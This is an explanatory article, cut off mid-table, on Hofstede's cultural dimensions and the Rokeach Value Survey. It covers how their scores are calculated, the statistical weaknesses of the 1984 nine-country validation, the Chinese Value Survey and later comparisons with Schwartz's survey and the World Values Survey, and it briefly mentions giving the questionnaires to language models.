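# Hofstede's cultural dimensions and the Rokeach Value Survey: their validity across cultures and their use with AI systems

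## What did Rokeach and Hofstede measure, and how are the scores calculated?

Hofstede's cultural dimensions are six scales for comparing national cultures. Geert Hofstede (1928–2020), a Dutch social psychologist, drew the first four from a survey of IBM employees and published them in 1980 in *Culture's Consequences*. The slightly older Rokeach Value Survey (RVS), by the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, asks people to rank 36 values by importance. In 1984, Hofstede and the psychologist Michael Bond checked the IBM dimensions against Rokeach-type data from students in nine countries. Thousands of studies have since used Hofstede's framework. Researchers now also give his questionnaire to language models, as in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), to see how closely the models' answers resemble those of particular countries. All of these comparisons use scores calculated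 from a short list of questions with simple arithmetic.

### Rokeach's two lists

Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. His survey therefore has two lists of 18 values. The terminal values are end states, such as a world at peace, and each has a short explanation. The *Instrumental and Terminal Values Worksheet* (2017), a teaching handout, reproduces these explanations, for example for freedom (independence, free choice), family security (taking care of loved ones), salvation (saved, eternal life) and wisdom (a mature understanding of life). The instrumental values are ways of behaving, such as being ambitious, honest, obedient, forgiving or self-controlled.

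Respondents see each list of 18 values in alphabetical order and rank the values from 1 (most important to them as a guiding principle) to 18 (least important). A full ranking gives 153 pairwise comparisons. The ranks on a list always add up to 171, so respondents cannot rank every value highly, and a rank does not show how strongly a person holds a value. To describe a group, researchers take the mean or median rank of each value.

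There are also shorter versions of the survey. In the *Rokeach Values Survey* handout from the University of Colorado, people tick the five values on each list that matter most to them and rank only those five. This is quicker than ranking all 18, but it doesn't show how people would order the other 13, and the results are not interchangeable with those from the full survey.

Schwartz (1994) quotes Rokeach as having selected the 36 values to be "reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable". This aim does not establish that people everywhere understand "salvation" or "equality" in the same way.

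Hofstede used the word "value" somewhat differently. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he described values as strong emotions with a plus and a minus pole, such as good against evil or clean against dirty. He thought that people acquire most of them before the age of ten and remain largely unaware of them, so researchers have to infer them from what people do, including how they fill in questionnaires. This difference shows in the two surveys. Rokeach's respondents judge named values directly, while Hofstede's mostly answer questions about jobs, bosses, health and nerves, from which the researcher infers their values.

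### The IBM survey

Hofstede joined IBM in 1965 and set up a personnel research department there. His team began with open interviews and used them to write about 150 questions with fixed answers, on topics such as pay, working conditions, job security and relations with the boss. Employees answered in two rounds, 1967–1969 and 1971–1973, in 20 languages. The two rounds produced more than 116,000 questionnaires from some 88,000 people in 72 countries.

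IBM wrote the survey questions to learn about its staff's attitudes and morale, not to compare national values, as Hofstede and his later collaborator Michael Minkov concede in the manual to the current questionnaire. The archive was still useful for comparing countries because the respondents were similar. Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, explains that he compared people in seven occupational categories across 40 national subsidiaries, which kept the employer and type of work constant while nationality varied. He calls such groups matched samples. But the respondents were not typical of their countries. They were mostly male, well-paid, highly educated white-collar workers, as Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) point out in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*. The scores therefore describe how IBM employees differed between countries, and Hofstede took those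 differences to reflect differences between the countries themselves.

Hofstede, a trained psychologist, first looked for patterns across individuals and, by his own account, struggled with this for a long time. The data made more sense to him once he averaged the answers by country. Secretaries and engineers answered differently, he recalled, but ranking the countries by the secretaries' answers gave the same order as ranking them by the engineers' answers. In *The Nationality of Theories*, a 2014 keynote dialogue with Mark Peterson, he said that this step unintentionally moved his interest from personal values to national cultures. From then on he treated each country as one case in his statistics, a method he called "ecological" analysis. Answers to two questions can be correlated across countries yet unrelated among the people within any one of them, so a dimension found this way primarily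 describes countries.

Hofstede kept the 40 countries with more than 50 respondents each and later added ten more countries and three regions. While on leave at a business school in Lausanne between 1971 and 1973, he also gave the questionnaire to its international students and reported the same dimensions. This was an early sign that the pattern was not specific to IBM, although business students and IBM staff are fairly similar.

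### Factor analysis and the six dimensions

Hofstede used factor analysis to reduce dozens of questions to four dimensions. The data can be laid out in a table with one row per country, one column per question, and each country's average answers in the cells. Two questions correlate positively if countries with high averages on one tend to have high averages on the other. The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (perfectly aligned).

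Suppose fear of contradicting the boss is common in the same countries where few employees want a boss who consults them. One number per country could then replace both columns with little loss of information. Factor analysis condenses the whole table in this way. It starts from the correlations between every pair of questions and finds a small number of new variables, called factors, that reproduce those correlations as closely as possible. Each question has a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is its correlation with that factor. Questions with high loadings on the same factor form a cluster, which is the basis for a dimension.

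The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. Hofstede borrowed "power distance" from the Dutch psychologist Mauk Mulder. According to *Power distance index (PDI)* (Groff, 2023), the IBM questions behind it were about fear of disagreeing with managers and the management style employees preferred, so the label fits them closely. "Masculinity" fits its questions less well. They contrasted pay and prestige with trust and good relations at work, and none was about gender roles. Hofstede chose the name because this was the only dimension on which men and women consistently scored differently. He did not think the data required a single solution, and in the BBVA essay he compared the social world to a cake that people can cut in different ways for different purposes.

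The table gives Hofstede and his colleagues' definitions of the six dimensions. For each dimension, the right-hand column gives one item from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), the current version of the instrument, and the kind of answer that raises a country's score.

| Dimension | A high score | A low score | Sample item, and the answer that raises the score |
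|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept an unequal distribution of power | They expect more equality and consultation | Importance, in an ideal job, of being consulted by the boss: low |
| Individualism | Loose ties; people look after themselves and their immediate family | Collectivism: close in-groups protect their members for life in exchange for loyalty | Importance of interesting work: high |
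| Masculinity | Distinct gender roles, with men assertive and focused on material success and women modest and tender | Femininity: both men and women are modest, tender and concerned with quality of life | Importance of chances for promotion: high |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations | People are at ease with them | Feeling nervous or tense: often |
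| Long-term orientation | Society fosters thrift, perseverance and adaptation | Society fosters respect for tradition, "face" and social obligations | Importance of thrift: high |
| Indulgence | Society leaves people fairly free to enjoy life and have fun | Restraint: strict norms limit such pleasures | Importance of keeping time free for fun: high |

Some of these items look odd as measures of values. For example, a respondent who reports poor health raises the national score for uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede reasoned that this dimension concerns stress about an unknown future, and that countries with high averages on one symptom of stress tend to have high averages on the others. An item is included because of that correlation between countries, even if its wording doesn't suggest what it is meant to measure.

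The last two dimensions came from surveys other than IBM's. Bond, working in Hong Kong, designed a survey with Chinese colleagues to find out whether Western researchers had missed something, and it was given to students in 23 countries. Three of its four dimensions correlated with Hofstede's. The fourth was new, and Hofstede adopted it as long-term orientation. Uncertainty avoidance did not appear in Bond's results because the Chinese survey lacked the relevant questions, just as the IBM survey had lacked questions about long-term orientation. Hofstede concluded that researchers' culture affects which dimensions they find. Minkov later derived the sixth dimension, indulgence, from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey.

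### From answers to a power distance score

Colleagues and students were asking Hofstede for his questions even before the 1980 book came out. In an appendix to the book he presented the first Values Survey Module (VSM), a selection from the IBM questionnaires with a few questions added from other sources, and revised versions followed in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. The VSM 2013 has 24 scored questions, four per dimension, and six more about the respondent's sex, age, education, job and nationality. All 24 use a five-point scale. For power distance, the manual by Hofstede and Minkov gives this formula, which *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reproduces along with the other five:

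$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

Here $m_{07}$ is the mean answer of the sample to question 07, and so on. The four questions are:

- 02: how important it is to have a boss one can respect (1 = of utmost importance, 5 = of very little or no importance)
- 07: how important it is to be consulted by the boss (same scale)
- 20: how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (1 = never, 5 = always)
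- 23: whether one should avoid at all cost a structure in which some subordinates have two bosses (1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree)

The signs in the formula are easy to misread because low numbers on the importance scale mean high importance. The index rises when respondents care little about consultation, which gives a high $m_{07}$, or care a great deal about a respected boss, which gives a low $m_{02}$ that the formula subtracts.

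Take two invented samples of office workers, similar in age, sex, education and job.

| Mean answer | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 02 (respected boss) | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Question 07 (consultation) | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Question 20 (fear of contradicting) | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Question 23 (two bosses) | 2.4 | 2.8 |

For sample A, the sum is 35(2.5 − 1.9) + 25(3.3 − 2.4) = 21 + 22.5 = 43.5. For sample B, it is 35(2.1 − 2.0) + 25(2.7 − 2.8) = 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. The scores are 43.5 + *C* and 1 + *C*, so they differ by 42.5 points whatever the value of *C*.

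The constant *C* does not measure anything. The manual lets users choose its value, for example to bring the scores into the range from 0 to 100. The two samples score 73.5 and 31 with *C* = 30, and 93.5 and 51 with *C* = 50, but the difference is 42.5 points either way. Gerlach and Eriksson reverse questions 02 and 23 before adding everything up. On a five-point scale, reversing normally means replacing *m* with 6 − *m*, which adds 360 points to every country's total and leaves the differences between countries unchanged. A statement such as "this group has a power distance of 74" therefore has meaning only in comparison with another group's score calculated with the same constant.

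The weights are large, so a one-point change in a sample's mean on question 07, say from "very important" to "of moderate importance", moves the index by 35 points. A one-point change on question 20 moves it by 25. The sum can range from −240 to +240, but in practice countries spread over about 100 points, so modest differences in average answers separate the top of the published ranking from the bottom. In the example, samples A and B differ by at most 0.6 of a scale point on any question.

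Large weights also magnify chance variation in the answers. In a sample of 20, one person who switches from 1 to 5 on question 07 shifts the index by 7 points. The manual advises against samples smaller than 20 and calls 50 an ideal size for a homogeneous group. Even with 50 respondents, the standard error of the index is about 8.6 points if individual answers have a standard deviation of one scale point and are unrelated across the four questions. The standard error of the difference between two such samples is about 12 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points but would be unlikely to produce one of 42.5.

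The other five indices are also the sum of two weighted differences and a constant, with weights of 25, 35 or 40. Papers sometimes miscopy the formulas. For example, *CulFiT* (2025), a paper on training language models, prints a weight of 25 in the masculinity formula where the manual has 35. That weight multiplies the difference between two means, so a half-point difference adds 12.5 points to the index instead of 17.5.

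### New samples and the published country scores

Most people know Hofstede's dimensions from a published list of country scores, which gives the United States 40 for power distance and 91 for individualism. Few of those scores come from the VSM 2013. The original ones come from the IBM data, and the later ones from extensions of that research or, in a few cases, from what the manual calls informed estimates. By 2010 the list covered between 76 and 93 countries, depending on the dimension. Hofstede's official website publishes it as the *Dimension data matrix*, in which a few scores fall outside the supposed range (Malaysia has 104 for power distance). The site also has a modified version that brings those scores back to 100. The consultancy The Culture Factor maintains a separate list, on which the individualism score of the United States fell markedly after an update based on newer research,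 according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Anyone who cites a country's "Hofstede score" therefore has to specify which list it comes from.

According to Hofstede, new studies with the VSM cannot be expected to reproduce his country scores, but they usually do reproduce the differences between countries. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa used the VSM to survey 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah. They compared the students' scores with IBM's scores for the Arabic-speaking region, which were based on 141 employees around 1970, and reported the mismatch as a surprise. Hofstede replied that the two groups were not comparable and that a match would have been the real surprise. He regarded the comparison among the seven student groups as more or less valid because those students were matched with one another. In that comparison, Syria had the largest power distance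 and Egypt the smallest.

Researchers can legitimately connect new data with the old list through what the manual calls anchoring. They include at least one country that already has a published score, find the difference between its new and published scores, and shift all the new scores by that amount. If sample B above came from the United States, *C* would have to be 39 to give the published 40, and sample A would then score 82.5. The procedure assumes that the United States has not changed since the IBM survey and that sample B differs from IBM's American staff in the same way as sample A differs from IBM's staff in its own country. Using several anchor countries and averaging the shifts makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

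The official *Values Survey Module* page restricts the instrument to matched samples from two or more societies, which rules out single-country studies and comparisons between individuals or organizations. A person can compute a personal score, but it mixes the society's influence with the person's own character, and nobody can separate the two from one set of answers.

### Reliability and validity

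A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, either across the questions of a scale or when researchers use it again. For consistency across questions the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, with *k* questions and an average correlation $\bar r$ between them (after reversing the ones that the formula subtracts), it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

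A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.70. With four questions, as in the VSM 2013, this requires an average correlation of about 0.37 between questions. Because Hofstede's scales describe countries, the correlations must be calculated across country means, and the manual recommends using at least ten countries. If alpha is low, the answers to the four questions do not rise and fall together, and two countries can get the same total for unrelated reasons. The VSM has drawn serious criticism on this point.

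A measure is valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. People's answers to four questions about satisfaction with pay might be highly correlated even though the questions don't measure power distance.

Researchers can't observe power distance directly, so they test the validity of its scores by correlation. One approach is to compare the scores with an independent measure of the same dimension, taken from other people with different questions. Gerlach and Eriksson treat a correlation above 0.60 as adequate, between 0.40 and 0.60 as inconclusive, and below 0.40 as inadequate. These thresholds are conventions, and fairly lenient ones, since two measures that correlate at *r* = 0.60 share only 36% of their variance.

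Hofstede relied more on a second approach, checking whether the scores correlate with facts about countries that the dimension should help to predict. His 2001 edition lists more than 400 significant correlations for the first five dimensions. For example, power distance correlates with income inequality, and individualism with national wealth and faster walking. These correlations are evidence that the scores are not noise, but it is harder to tell from them what the scores measure. Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, so a scale that tracked only wealth would also correlate with many things. The number of significant results also means little without knowing how many correlations were tested, and with 40 countries a correlation of about 0.31 is already significant at the usual 5% level.

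Independent measures of the first kind have become easier to find since 1980. The Schwartz Value Survey, by psychologist Shalom Schwartz, takes many of its items from Rokeach, but respondents rate each value instead of ranking the whole list. The World Values Survey has been run in repeated waves since the 1980s, using nationally representative samples of adults, and now covers more than 100 societies. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses items from that survey to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression.

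## Did Rokeach data from nine countries confirm Hofstede's dimensions?

In 1982, Sik Hung Ng, Michael Bond and seven colleagues published a comparison of students' values in nine Asian and Pacific countries. They had used a modified version of the Rokeach Value Survey, and Hofstede had no part in collecting the data. Two years later, Hofstede and Bond reported in *Hofstede's Culture Dimensions* that these data contained all four of the IBM dimensions. The article's full title calls this "an independent validation". But their comparison covered only six countries, so luck or a single broad contrast, such as the one between rich and poor countries, could produce much of the agreement.

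### How Hofstede and Bond reanalyzed the data

Bond presented the nine-country data at a conference in Bhubaneswar, India, in December 1980, right after *Culture's Consequences* appeared, and Hofstede was the discussant. As Hofstede recalled in 2014, Bond's team had analyzed the answers of individual students. He suggested comparing country averages instead, as he had done with the IBM data, and Bond agreed.

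This change can alter the results completely. Hofstede (2006), in *What did GLOBE really measure?*, gives an example from IBM. Two of the questions used to measure uncertainty avoidance were about stress at work and plans to stay with the company for more than five years. Among individual employees, the two were negatively correlated, so people under more stress were less inclined to stay. Among countries, the correlation was positive. An analysis of individuals would not have grouped these questions, and uncertainty avoidance would not have appeared. Bond's original analysis was therefore not a test of Hofstede's dimensions.

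For the reanalysis, Hofstede and Bond ran a factor analysis on the averages of the nine countries, which gave each country a score on each of five factors. Six of the nine countries were also among the 53 countries and regions in Hofstede's extended IBM study. For those six, they correlated the five sets of factor scores with the four sets of IBM scores, producing 20 correlations. They concluded that "each of Hofstede's dimensions can be distinctly identified" in the Rokeach data.

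In 2014, Hofstede recalled four factors, each significantly correlated with one of his dimensions, but the published abstract gives five. He may have been counting only the factors that matched. The number matters because each extra factor is another chance for a match.

One strength of the design was that students judged the importance of values such as freedom and obedience, while IBM employees answered questions about their bosses. A shared quirk of wording or company culture therefore can't explain agreement between the two sets of results. Differences in age and income between students and employees matter less than they might seem to, because a correlation depends only on differences between countries. If students everywhere value security less than employees do, the correlation isn't affected, provided that the student groups resemble one another.

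### Nine countries and 36 values

The usual advice in factor analysis is to have many more cases than variables. Here the cases were nine countries, while the standard Rokeach survey has 36 values.

The advice follows from geometry. Two points always lie on a line, three points always lie on a plane, and nine countries always fit into a space of eight dimensions, however many values the survey covers. If the analyst extracts factors as principal components, the most common method, eight factors will perfectly reproduce any table with nine rows, even one of random numbers. The largest five of those eight must account for at least five-eighths (62.5%) of the variance. So finding that five factors explain most of the variation among nine countries is not evidence that culture has five dimensions.

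The correlations behind the analysis are equally unreliable. The 36 values form 630 pairs. With nine countries, a correlation must reach about ±0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, and about 32 of the 630 pairs would reach that by chance even if the values were all unrelated. Some of the resulting factors may therefore be due to chance, and adding or removing one country could change them.

Hofstede answered this objection in 2006 while defending his reanalysis of GLOBE, a survey of about 17,000 managers in 62 societies. He had factor-analyzed 78 of its questions across 56 countries. He argued that the warning about too few cases does not apply to country averages, because the relevant number is how many individuals the averages are based on, which in his reanalysis was more than 15,000.

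He was right about one kind of error. With 100 students per country, say, the standard error of a country's average is only a tenth of the standard deviation among its students, so the averages are fairly precise. But precise averages don't make up for having so few countries. A researcher who measured the height and weight of nine people almost without error still wouldn't know much about how height and weight are related in other people.

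Hofstede's argument works better if it is only about the nine countries, because the five factors then summarize how nine groups of students differed, with no wider population to generalize to. But Hofstede and Bond used the factors to support dimensions that were supposed to describe countries in general.

### Could 20 correlations across six countries match by chance?

With six countries, large correlations between unrelated things are common. If two sets of six numbers are unrelated and normally distributed, the probability that their correlation is at least *c*, in either direction, is

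$$P(|r| \ge c) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}c^3$$

With six countries, a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction turns up by chance 31% of the time, and one of 0.7 or more 12% of the time. A correlation must reach 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level (two-tailed). Even a significant correlation is very imprecise. One of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.98, so the underlying relation could be almost perfect or almost absent.

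Having five factors to choose from makes a good match even easier to find. Even if none of the five is related to a given dimension, the best match among them will correlate with it at about 0.69 or more half of the time.

If the factors were unrelated to Hofstede's dimensions and the 20 correlations were independent of one another, an average of one correlation would fall beyond ±0.81 by chance. If any such correlation counts as a match, each dimension would have a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of matching at least one of the five factors. The probability that all four dimensions would do so is 0.226⁴, or about 0.26%. If each dimension must match a different factor, as the word "distinctly" suggests, the probability is below 0.08%.

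On these assumptions, luck is a poor explanation. But they are generous to Hofstede and Bond, and the result is sensitive to them:

| What counts as a match | Probability that all four dimensions match by chance |
|---|---|
| Beyond ±0.81, with a different factor for each dimension | Below 0.08% |
| Beyond ±0.81, with any factor | 0.26% |
| Beyond ±0.73 (the one-tailed 5% threshold, if the analyst accepts either direction), with any factor | 2.8% |
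| Beyond ±0.73, if two of the dimensions order the six countries so similarly that they amount to one | 6.9% |

The probabilities in the table also hold only if the analysts chose one factor solution before they looked at the correlations. In the GLOBE reanalysis, by contrast, Hofstede tried an eight-factor and a five-factor solution, reported both, and found the five-factor one clearer. Picking the better of two solutions can at most double the probabilities in the table, which would raise the last one to about 14%.

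Even 14% is fairly low, so the most likely explanation is that the students' values really are related to the IBM scores. But this relation need not consist of four separate dimensions.

### National wealth as a rival explanation

In the IBM data, power distance and individualism both correlated strongly with national wealth, and therefore with each other. The correlation between them almost disappeared when Hofstede controlled for wealth. So in a group of both rich and poor countries, any factor that separates the rich from the poor is likely to correlate with both dimensions.

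A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that two of six countries are rich and four are poor, and that two measures are unrelated except that the rich countries score higher on both. If the gap between the two groups is five times the standard deviation within each group, the measures will correlate at about 0.85. This correlation would reflect only which two countries are rich, though it could be mistaken for close agreement across all six.

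Hofstede knew about this problem and usually dealt with it by controlling for wealth or analyzing rich and poor countries separately. Neither is practical with six countries. A correlation that controls for wealth would have to reach 0.88 to be significant, and splitting the countries would leave about three in each group.

Wealth is unlikely to explain all four matches. In the IBM data, it had no relation to masculinity and only a weak one to uncertainty avoidance. But countries can also differ in language, religion or colonial history, and six cases are too few to distinguish the effects of those differences from a dimension of values.

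Hofstede's work on GLOBE suggests what the same procedure finds with more countries. He condensed GLOBE's 18 country scores into five factors and correlated these with his own dimensions across 48 countries. Power distance (−0.66), individualism (0.61) and uncertainty avoidance (−0.54) all correlated most strongly with the same factor, which also correlated with national wealth (0.75). Masculinity did not correlate significantly with any of the five factors, although it did correlate with GLOBE's two assertiveness scores taken together (0.43). GLOBE's questions were about society in general rather than the respondents' own lives, so weaker correlations than with Rokeach's values are to be expected. Still, if the true correlations are around 0.6, a sample of six countries will show a significant one only about a quarter of the time, so four clean matches from six countries would be partly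 luck.

### Independent data but not an independent analysis

Ng's team collected its data without Hofstede, for its own purposes and with an American psychologist's list of values, so in this sense the data were independent. The analysis was not independent, because Hofstede proposed the method, helped carry it out, and knew how the six countries scored on his dimensions. Bond also belonged to both teams.

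The analyst chooses the number of factors, their names, and how to rotate them (realign them so that they are easier to interpret). An analyst who knows which result would confirm a theory can make choices that favor it without noticing. This doesn't imply that anyone deliberately distorted the results.

A stricter test would specify in advance which of Rokeach's values should define each dimension. Power distance, for example, might be defined by a high importance of being obedient and a low importance of equality. Someone who had never seen the IBM scores would then calculate the four scales from the student data. Only four correlations would count instead of 20, each with a predicted direction. If the four were independent, the probability of all of them passing the ±0.81 threshold in the predicted direction by chance would be 0.025⁴, or about one in 2.6 million. Estimates from six countries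 would still be imprecise, but a match would be much harder to dismiss.

Such predictions would also show what the matching factors measure. A factor can correlate with power distance across six countries even if none of its values concerns authority. Its loadings have to make sense too, and it is much easier to find a sensible interpretation of loadings after seeing them than to predict them.

According to Hofstede's 2014 account, he and Bond were pleased with the agreement but wondered how far it reflected "our similar Western researchers' minds". Rokeach's list was American, and the IBM questionnaire came from an American company with a largely European research staff. Bond's Chinese survey, the source of long-term orientation, was meant to test this possibility.

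### The Chinese Value Survey

Bond's Chinese colleagues proposed the 40 items in the Chinese Value Survey. Local colleagues gave the survey to 50 male and 50 female students in each country, and in 1987 the team published results for 22 countries under the collective name Chinese Culture Connection. Hofstede later gave the number as 23. The team again ran the factor analysis on country averages and found four factors.

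This was a much better test than the one in 1984. Twenty of the countries also had IBM scores (Minkov and Hofstede, 2010, *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*). With 20 countries, a correlation needs to reach only 0.44 to be significant, and an observed 0.85 would have a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.94 instead of 0.12 to 0.98. The items came from people with no stake in the IBM dimensions. But the team still had fewer countries than items, so the factors remained somewhat uncertain.

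Three of the factors correlated strongly with IBM dimensions, one each with power distance, individualism and masculinity. Bond's team read these matches as evidence for two robust themes, which they called collectivism and compassion. They may have counted two themes rather than three because power distance and individualism overlap so much. On this reading, the Chinese survey confirmed that countries differ in collectivism and in something like Hofstede's contrast between masculine and feminine cultures, but it gave less support for power distance as a separate dimension.

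Uncertainty avoidance was the only one of the four matches from 1984 that the better test did not reproduce. Hofstede's explanation, a lack of relevant questions, is plausible. But Rokeach's list has no items on stress at work, company rules or plans to stay with an employer either, and Hofstede and Bond still found uncertainty avoidance in the Rokeach data. If a missing match means only that the right questions were missing, no result could count against the dimension. To support the explanation, someone would have to say which of Rokeach's values stand in for uncertainty avoidance and why none of the 40 Chinese items could do the same.

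Minkov and Hofstede list the items that defined the remaining Chinese factor, with their loadings:

| Positive pole | Loading | Negative pole | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.76 | Personal steadiness and stability | −0.76 |
| Ordering relationships by status | 0.64 | Protecting one's "face" | −0.72 |
| Thrift | 0.63 | Respect for tradition | −0.62 |
| Having a sense of shame | 0.61 | Returning greetings, favors and gifts | −0.58 |

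Bond named the factor Confucian Work Dynamism because most of the items appear in the teachings of Confucius. This is true of both poles, so countries with low and high scores emphasize different parts of the same tradition, and a low score doesn't make a country less Confucian. Hofstede renamed the factor long-term orientation, arguing that people in at most six of the 23 countries had heard of Confucius. He read the positive pole as concerned mainly with the future and the negative pole as concerned with the past and present. Thrift and persistence fit this reading well, but ordering relationships by status fits it less well. Critics have attacked both the name and the interpretation, and Minkov and Hofstede reply that naming dimensions is more of an art than a science.

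Hofstede adopted the factor because it correlated with economic growth. Across countries, its correlation with growth between 1965 and 1984 was 0.70, whereas the IBM dimensions had correlated only with the level of wealth. But the growth came before or during the survey, so prosperity could have shaped the students' values as easily as the reverse.

In 2003 the management scholar Tony Fang objected that many of the Chinese items are redundant because they mean nearly the same thing. Minkov and Hofstede answer that Fang relied on the meanings of the Chinese words and not on data, and that the test of a country-level dimension is whether its items correlate across countries. Their answer is consistent with Hofstede's method, but it does not fully resolve the objection. Near-synonyms also tend to correlate across countries, which makes the factor look stronger than it is.

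Later studies with other questionnaires found similar contrasts. An African Values Survey, with items proposed by Africans and given to students in 14 countries, also placed African and East Asian countries at opposite ends. Minkov and Hofstede took ten World Values Survey items that seemed related to long-term orientation, including thrift, perseverance, religious faith and national pride, and analyzed them across 38 countries. They had predicted one factor but found two, the first of which resembled collectivism. The second correlated at 0.81 with the original long-term orientation scores after its direction was reversed, but only 13 countries had both scores, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.94. This second factor also predicted economic growth in the years after the survey, a more demanding test than the original correlation with past growth. Minkov has since revised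 the dimension.

### The same survey 20 years later

Allen, Ng and colleagues (2007), in *Two decades of change in cultural values and economic development*, repeated Ng's 1982 survey in eight East Asian and Pacific nations in 2002. As far as possible, they used the same questionnaire, the same way of choosing respondents and the same collaborators. Repeating the survey can show whether the differences found in 1982 lasted or were peculiar to the students sampled that year.

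In both 1982 and 2002, the nations differed on at least one dimension, which contrasted submission with what the researchers called Dionysian values, after the Greek god of wine. This counts against the idea that Ng's original data were mostly noise. It is less informative about Hofstede's dimensions, because Allen and colleagues reclassified both rounds of data using Schwartz's country-level dimensions instead. These include mastery versus harmony and hierarchy versus egalitarianism.

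In these results, richer nations tended toward Dionysian values, autonomy and egalitarianism, while poorer ones tended toward submission, hierarchy and embeddedness (Schwartz's term for close ties to the group). Wealth may therefore explain some of the 1984 matches, since power distance and individualism divide rich and poor countries in much the same way.

Values and economic development seem to have influenced each other. Nations that endorsed mastery over harmony in 1982 grew faster economically in the following years, and a nation's economic development in 1982 predicted how its values on submission and hierarchy would change. With eight nations, a correlation must reach 0.71 to be significant, so these findings need support from larger samples. If they hold, the students' values changed partly according to how rich their countries already were, and scores from IBM employees around 1970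 may not describe the same countries a generation later.

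## Do larger value surveys place countries where Hofstede and Rokeach data do?

Researchers have since pooled Rokeach data from 32 countries and compared Hofstede's scores with those from Schwartz's survey and the World Values Survey. These sources agree fairly well on which countries' people emphasize independence and which emphasize duty to the group. The evidence for agreement on other dimensions is much weaker.

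Two surveys agree on structure if the same values go together in both, for example if countries that prize obedience also prize politeness. They agree on position if each country scores about the same in both.

Agreement on structure, meaning the correlations between values, is a weaker claim than agreement on countries' positions. Suppose someone took two identical data sets and shuffled the country names in one, so that Japan's answers were assigned to Brazil. The correlations would still match, but the countries' positions would not. If each country had the same scores in both surveys, however, the correlations would have to match too. Anyone who relies on a particular country's score therefore needs the surveys to agree on position.

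### How Schwartz built on Rokeach

Rokeach collected values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, and kept those that overlapped least. According to Schwartz, Rokeach had no theory of which types of values a survey should cover and doubted that his 36 values could be reduced to a few factors.

Schwartz initially drew heavily on Rokeach's ideas and lists, as de Wet et al. (2022) note, but he wanted a theory to predict how values relate to one another. He reasoned that all people must meet biological needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups functioning. He used these requirements to derive ten types of values, such as achievement, benevolence and tradition, and arranged them in a circle. Neighboring types serve compatible goals, while opposite types tend to conflict. Achievement is opposite benevolence, for instance, because pursuing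 personal success can get in the way of helping others.

The Schwartz Value Survey has 56 values. Fifty-two represent the ten types, and the other four represent a possible eleventh, spirituality. Like Rokeach, Schwartz presented the values in two lists, one terminal and one instrumental. Respondents rate each value from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators gathered 97 samples with 25,863 people from 44 countries, mostly teachers and students. For each sample, a computer program mapped the values, placing strongly correlated ones close together. Schwartz then checked whether the values of each type occupied a separate region. All ten types did so in only 29% of the samples, although the types that mixed were usually neighbors on Schwartz's circle of values. The broader pattern was much more consistent, with openness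 to change opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples and concern for one's own success opposite concern for others in 94. Rokeach's distinction between terminal and instrumental values did not appear on the maps.

These maps show how values are related among individuals. To compare countries, Schwartz analyzed national averages separately and found seven types of values. They form three pairs of opposites, with autonomy split into two types. The table follows the definitions in *Are Hofstede's and Schwartz's values frameworks equally predictive across contexts?* (Ng and Lim, 2019).

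| Country-level type | What such societies emphasize | Example values | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | Identifying with the group and its shared way of life | Social order, obedience, respect for tradition | Autonomy |
| Intellectual autonomy | Pursuing one's own ideas | Curiosity, creativity, broadmindedness | Embeddedness |
| Affective autonomy | Pursuing one's own enjoyment | Pleasure, an exciting life | Embeddedness |
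| Hierarchy | Unequal roles, with duties attached to each | Social power, authority, wealth | Egalitarianism |
| Egalitarianism | Voluntary cooperation between moral equals | Equality, social justice, honesty | Hierarchy |
| Mastery | Getting ahead and changing one's surroundings | Ambition, success, daring | Harmony |
| Harmony | Fitting into the social and natural world | Unity with nature, a world at peace | Mastery |

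Schwartz originally called embeddedness "conservatism", and some researchers call it "conservation".

### What the pooled Rokeach data show

In 2011, Christin-Melanie Vauclair and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies that used the Rokeach Value Survey. It covered 344 samples with 44,047 respondents from 32 countries and five ethnic groups. They asked whether Schwartz's country-level structure also appears in data from Rokeach's older list.

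The 23 values that the Rokeach and Schwartz surveys share have largely similar positions on the two surveys' maps. The correlations on the two axes were 0.85 and 0.51 for students and 0.76 and 0.59 for teachers. All four are significant, since the threshold with 23 values is about 0.41. But the match is much weaker on the second axis, where the maps share only 26% to 35% of their variance. Such maps also have no fixed orientation, so researchers must align them before comparing them, which tends to raise the correlations a little.

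Country scores matched much less consistently. The table gives the correlations across the 29 countries that have both Rokeach and Schwartz scores. The confidence intervals treat these countries as a random sample.

| Value type | Correlation between Rokeach and Schwartz scores | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.83 |
| Mastery | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.61 |
| Autonomy | 0.14 | −0.24 to 0.48 |
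| Harmony | −0.08 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

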